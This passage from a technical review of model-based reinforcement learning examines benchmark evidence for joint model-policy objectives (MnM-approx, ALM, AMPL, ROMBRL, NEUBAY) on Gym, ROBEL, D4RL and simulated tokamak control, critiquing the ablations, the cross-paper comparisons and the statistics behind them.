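MnM-approx drops the log-ratio penalty from the policy's reward, so its policy trains the same way as MBPO's. The two methods differ only in the model's loss, where MnM-approx replaces maximum likelihood with the classifier and value terms.

On three locomotion tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of simulated tasks, MnM-approx and MBPO did about equally well. They differed on ROBEL, a robot-manipulation benchmark in which contact between the robot and objects makes the dynamics hard to model. MBPO did poorly on three of the four ROBEL tasks and often did worse than SAC, which uses no model. MnM-approx beat MBPO on all four, with a p-value of at most 0.03 on each, and beat SAC on two. Luck is not a plausible explanation for its advantage over MBPO, because four independent results this strong would occur less than once in a million times if the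 two methods were equally good.

It is unclear which part of the new loss produced the ROBEL result. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the classifier makes the model more accurate. As in the drawer comparison, however, they did not test a version without the value term. The result is therefore good evidence that maximum likelihood is not the best loss for these tasks, but weaker evidence that the model should train on return.

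"Mismatched No More" also tests, on one ROBEL task, two other losses that take value into account. Value-aware model learning (VAML) trains the model to get the value of the next state right. Value-weighted maximum likelihood, proposed by Lambert and colleagues, gives more weight to some recorded transitions. Both did poorly. MnM-approx also relies on learned values, so bad value estimates alone don't explain why the two losses did worse. However, one task is not enough to rank the losses.

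MnM-approx also outperformed VMBPO on the three locomotion tasks, with one-sided p-values of 0.04, less than 0.005 and 0.03. This is weak evidence about how lower and upper bounds compare, because the VMBPO curves came from the VMBPO paper, so the implementations differ. MnM-approx's policy also maximises ordinary reward instead of the bound, and VMBPO's bias towards lucky outcomes should matter little in deterministic simulators.

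### Where ALM's advantage comes from

ALM, which trains an encoder, a latent-space model and a policy together, shows larger margins over its baselines, but those baselines are less closely matched to it. In 2022, Ghugare and colleagues compared ALM with earlier methods after 200,000 environment steps, a small budget for these tasks. The table gives mean returns and standard deviations for three of their five tasks. ALM's results come from five training runs with different random seeds.

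| Method | Humanoid (simplified) | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALM, three-step model | 5,306 ± 437 | 10,789 ± 366 | 3,006 ± 1,183 |
| SAC-SVG, two-step model | 501 ± 37 | 8,752 ± 1,785 | 448 ± 1,139 |
| SAC-SVG, three-step model | 472 ± 85 | 9,220 ± 1,431 | 878 ± 1,533 |
| SLBO | 1,377 ± 150 | 1,097 ± 166 | 207 ± 108 |
| SAC (no model) | 1,470 ± 794 | 3,460 ± 1,326 | 166 ± 1,318 |

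ALM had the highest return on four of the five tasks. The most relevant baseline is SAC-SVG, which also improves its policy by following gradients through a learned model but trains that model to reconstruct observations. The tenfold gap between ALM and SAC-SVG on the humanoid task exaggerates ALM's advantage over likelihood-style training in general. SAC-SVG scored lower than SAC there, so it had barely begun to learn. On HalfCheetah, where both methods learned to run, ALM's return was 17% higher than the better SAC-SVG version's.

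Ghugare and colleagues attribute the difference to training the representations and the model on the policy's objective, but they note that the architectures differ. SAC-SVG uses a recurrent network to predict observations, whereas ALM predicts a compact representation. The baseline scores come from earlier papers, so implementation and tuning also differ.

ALM's practical advantage is speed. It matched the data efficiency of MBPO and of REDQ, a model-free method with many value networks, without using an ensemble. Its updates were about ten times as fast as MBPO's and six times as fast as REDQ's. When Ghugare and colleagues rewrote REDQ's code to train its networks in parallel, REDQ became three times as fast, but ALM still took half as long.

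The ablations are more informative about the objective than the comparison with SAC-SVG, because each one removes a single term and keeps everything else the same. Removing the KL term, which trains the encoder and the latent-space model to agree, hurt performance the most. Removing the classifier term from the policy's reward made learning less stable, especially on the ant and walker tasks. Removing the value term from the encoder and model's objective had little effect.

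ALM's gains can't simply be credited to training the model on return, because the value term, which pulls the model towards outcomes that are good for the policy, seems to add little. Ghugare and colleagues suggest that this term mainly encourages exploration, which overestimated Q-values may already do. Another likely reason is that the tasks are deterministic, which leaves an optimistic model little to reweight.

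A third ablation suggests that ALM's representations contribute to its performance. Ghugare and colleagues found that TD3, a model-free method, learned faster with the encoder that ALM's objective produces than without it, using the same architecture and settings. This fits the result described earlier, in which Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues reduced ALM to a model-free agent with one latent-prediction loss and performance dropped only on the humanoid.

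The classifier term seems to be the part of the coupling that helps. It acts as a form of pessimism, keeping the policy in states that the model predicts well.

### Does a fixed model do better offline?

Researchers usually evaluate offline methods on D4RL, a collection of fixed datasets for simulated control. A normalised score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. The MuJoCo datasets cover three robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d) and are named after the policies that collected them, from "random" to "medium-expert".

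Yang and colleagues tested AMPL in 2022 on 16 D4RL datasets with five seeds. AMPL periodically retrains its model on recorded data, giving more weight to transitions that the current policy would visit. It averaged 83.8, compared with 61.7 for the best of eight baselines, the model-free method TD3+BC. A version of AMPL that trains its model once, by ordinary maximum likelihood, is a more useful comparison. The last column gives the range for three versions that retrain the model but estimate the weights by other published methods.

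| Datasets | Model trained once | AMPL | Retrained with other weight estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D (3) | 82.7 | 114.3 | 88.9 to 99.7 |
| MuJoCo (9) | 67.5 | 76.1 | 55.1 to 60.0 |
| Adroit, a robot hand (4) | 62.4 | 78.2 | 47.7 to 65.4 |
| All 16 | 69.1 | 83.8 | 62.8 to 67.8 |

AMPL scored higher than the fixed-model version on 15 datasets and tied on one. It gained most in the mazes, where reweighting should matter most because a good policy has to join pieces of different recorded routes and so visits states in very different proportions from the data. On MuJoCo, two Hopper datasets account for nearly two-thirds of the total gain, and HalfCheetah scores hardly changed. On two of the nine MuJoCo datasets, AMPL scored just as well when its policy used no simulated data, so a better model loss could not have helped much there.

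The last column shows that the benefit of a policy-dependent model loss depends on how well the agent estimates where its policy goes. Over all 16 datasets, retraining with any of the other three weight estimates did worse than never retraining. Yang and colleagues found that two of these estimators often gave nearly all the weight to a few records and sometimes gave almost every record the same weight.

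Chen and colleagues cite a comparison of AMPL with MOBILE (Sun and colleagues, 2023) when they warn against return-driven model updates offline. MOBILE trains an ensemble of models once by maximum likelihood and penalises the policy where the models are uncertain.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) lists MOBILE's results on the nine MuJoCo datasets that were also used to test AMPL. MOBILE averages 96.7 and AMPL 76.1, and MOBILE scores higher on all nine.

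However, AMPL is a poor example of return-driven adaptation because its weighted likelihood never rewards the model for predicting high return. AMPL and MOBILE also train their policies differently. AMPL used the same policy-regularisation setting on every dataset, while MOBILE, according to Ni, Derman and colleagues, followed the usual practice of tuning settings for each one. When the rest of the algorithm stays the same, as in Yang and colleagues' ablation, the adapted model performs better.

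Comparisons across papers are also unreliable because the same method can score very differently from one paper to another. The next table gives the average scores that three papers report on the same nine datasets.

| Method | How the model trains | AMPL paper (2022) | Ni, Derman and colleagues' list (2025) | ROMBRL paper (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | No model | 73.0 | 77.5 | 80.4 |
| MOPO | Once, by likelihood | 43.8 | 85.2 | – |
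| COMBO | Once, by likelihood | 43.7 | 82.0 | 89.3 |
| MOBILE | Once, by likelihood | – | 96.7 | 95.9 |
| AMPL | Retrained by weighted likelihood | 76.1 | – | – |
| RAMBO | Adversarially | – | 83.7 | 82.7 |
| MoDAP | Fine-tuned during policy training | – | 91.7 | – |

AMPL's score is much higher than the COMBO score reported in the AMPL paper, but lower than the COMBO scores in the other two papers. On walker2d-medium, COMBO scored 0.5 in Yang and colleagues' runs and 81.9 in the 2025 list. Yang and colleagues ran the official code with its recommended settings, so the low score isn't a sign of carelessness. But MOPO's and COMBO's scores each vary by more than 40 points between papers, about twice the gap between AMPL and MOBILE, so this comparison is not good evidence for Chen and colleagues' warning, though the warning may still be right.

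The same list allows a rough comparison of adversarial and likelihood training. Across twelve datasets, including three collected by random policies, RAMBO averages 68.9, MOPO 70.3, COMBO 66.8 and MOBILE 80.0. RAMBO has the highest score of the 16 listed methods on one HalfCheetah dataset, but on walker2d-medium-expert it scores 68.3 to MOPO's 112.9. In these results, an adversarial model has no consistent advantage over a fixed model with an uncertainty penalty.

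### ROMBRL with and without noise

Chen and colleagues tested ROMBRL by adding random noise to the environment after training, with a standard deviation equal to 5% of each state change. They ran three seeds and averaged the scores from the last 100 training epochs.

| Method | Nine datasets, no noise | Nine datasets, noise | Twelve datasets, noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 | 77.7 |
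| MOBILE | 95.9 | 85.3 | 70.7 |
| RORL (robust, no model) | 89.5 | 78.7 | 62.3 |
| CQL (no model) | 80.4 | 77.5 | 60.7 |
| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 | 55.8 |
| COMBO | 89.3 | 72.2 | 55.5 |
| EDAC (no model) | 93.0 | 68.3 | 53.7 |

Under noise, ROMBRL ranked first on seven of the twelve datasets and second on four. Without noise, it scored slightly below MOBILE and EDAC. Chen and colleagues see the lower score as an expected drawback of preparing for the worst case.

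The table probably overstates how much the noise harmed the baselines. Their noiseless scores come from a public repository, OfflineRL-Kit, but Chen and colleagues ran the noise test themselves. The difference between the columns therefore includes any failure to reproduce the published results, which can be large, as COMBO's scores show. Evaluating the same trained policies with and without noise would remove this problem.

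Some results look like failed training runs. On hopper-medium-expert, MOBILE averaged 79.6 with a standard deviation of 45.5. Two runs near 112 and one near 15 would produce those figures. If all three had scored 112, MOBILE's average over the twelve datasets would be 73.4 instead of 70.7, still below ROMBRL's. Two Walker2d datasets account for 60% of RAMBO's gap to ROMBRL. On one of them, RAMBO scored 13.7, compared with 85.0 without noise in the 2025 list.

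The noise in this test is random, not chosen to hurt the policy, and nobody compared ROMBRL's predicted worst-case return with its real return. The result is useful evidence that ROMBRL's policies tolerate small disturbances, but not that its objective is a valid lower bound on real return.

Chen and colleagues tested ROMBRL's update rule on one dataset, walker2d-medium. Simple alternating updates gave the lowest return. Adding the policy's implicit gradient with a fixed multiplier improved it only marginally. The full rule, which also learns the multiplier, did much better. They conclude that the policy's update has to account in advance for changes in the constraint as well as in the model.

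That may be right, but the full rule both learns the multiplier and accounts for the multiplier's response in the policy's gradient. Testing a version with a learned multiplier but no implicit gradient would separate their effects. If that version did nearly as well, the benefit would come mainly from keeping the uncertainty set at a fixed size. This is plausible because the implicit term vanishes when the model is exactly the worst one in the set.

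### Controlling a simulated fusion reactor

The MuJoCo simulators are deterministic, so Chen and colleagues also tested ROMBRL on three highly random tasks in tokamak control. A tokamak confines hot plasma for nuclear fusion. In each task, the agent had to make ion rotation, electron density or βN (an indicator of how efficient the fusion process is) follow a target. It trained on 111,305 recorded transitions. The table shows tracking errors over three seeds, so lower numbers are better.

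| Method | βN | Density | Rotation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 70.9 | 60.0 | 10.6 | 47.1 |
| CQL (no model) | 78.4 | 87.3 | 39.2 | 68.3 |
| COMBO | 84.3 | 67.0 | 69.6 | 73.6 |
| EDAC (no model) | 63.4 | 112.5 | 95.4 | 90.4 |
| MOBILE | 133.9 | 75.0 | 257.6 | 155.5 |
| BAMCTS (model-based) | 111.3 | 79.6 | 305.6 | 165.5 |
| RAMBO | 121.1 | 81.3 | 300.3 | 167.6 |

ROMBRL had the lowest error on two tasks and the second-lowest on the third. MOBILE, which came closest to ROMBRL under noise on D4RL, did much worse on these tasks. CQL, which uses no model, was the best baseline on average. Rotation alone accounts for about three-quarters of ROMBRL's average advantage over MOBILE. RAMBO's rotation error has a standard deviation of 260.5, nearly as large as the error itself.

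Chen and colleagues measure the size of each improvement by Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation, and treat a value of 2 or more as statistically significant. With only three runs per method, d = 2 corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The improvements over RAMBO (1.9) and BAMCTS (2.0) are therefore large but not firmly established, while those over CQL (4.3) and MOBILE (3.2) are better supported.

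The "real" environment in this test is an ensemble of neural networks trained on data from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. A policy could score well by exploiting the ensemble's errors, and the ensemble may be unusually easy to imitate with a dynamics model built from similar networks. The results are the best evidence here that joint training can work when outcomes are random, but they do not show how the policies would perform on the tokamak itself.

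### Ensembles and tuning

Details unrelated to the model's objective can matter as much as the objective. NEUBAY, the method of Ni, Derman and colleagues, trains 100 models once by maximum likelihood and gives its policy a memory so that it can adapt to whichever model it is acting in. The policy is trained to maximise average return over the models, with no penalty for uncertainty. Simulated trajectories run until the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the data, which often takes hundreds of steps.

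NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, level with MOBILE's 80.0. Reducing the ensemble from 100 models to five lowered the average to 65.9. Stopping trajectories earlier, at the 90th percentile of disagreement on the recorded data, lowered it to 22.5 because the agent relied too heavily on inflated value estimates. Neither change affects the loss each model trains on. For comparison, retraining the model raised AMPL's score by 14.7 points across its 16 datasets, and ROMBRL led MOBILE by 7.0 points under noise.

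Ensembles also complicate the comparison between ROMBRL and MOBILE, which handle uncertainty in different ways. A joint objective may partly substitute for a larger ensemble, or it may just benefit from a better implementation. Only an ablation within one codebase can distinguish between these explanations.

Tuning is a further problem for offline results. Ni, Derman and colleagues say they chose two settings per dataset by how well the final policy did in the true environment, and that their baselines followed the same practice. An agent with only a fixed dataset could not do this. The effect can be large, as on hopper-medium, where adding an uncertainty penalty raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8. A method with more settings to adjust has more chances to find such an improvement.

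*VIPO* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has the highest average in the 2025 list, 83.6, but does not use a joint objective. It adds a second term to the likelihood loss that penalises the model when its value estimates disagree with values learned directly from the data. These are values of the policy that collected the data, so the loss does not change as the new policy improves. Value information can therefore be useful in a model's loss even when the loss does not depend on the policy being trained.

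### What the benchmarks leave untested

The tested algorithms depart from their theorems, so a high score is not evidence that a method's bound holds. Often the departure made the method work, as when MnM-approx omits a penalty and ALM reduces the weight on its classifier term. When Yang and colleagues restored the theorem's weights to AMPL's policy penalty, the average score fell from 83.8 to 46.6, well below the score of the version with a fixed model. The experiments support some components of the joint objectives, such as consistency between encoder and model or model accuracy in the states the policy visits, more than they support maximising a bound.

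The online experiments for MnM-approx and ALM used baselines from 2021 or earlier, before DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. The results show that both methods were competitive at the time, but not how they would compare with current world-model agents.

The comparisons in this section also do not record cost separately. A benchmark that measures only return would rank the crossing above the detour. It would have ranked TD-MPC2 first on all seven tasks in the SPOWL experiments, where TD-MPC2 also had the highest cost.
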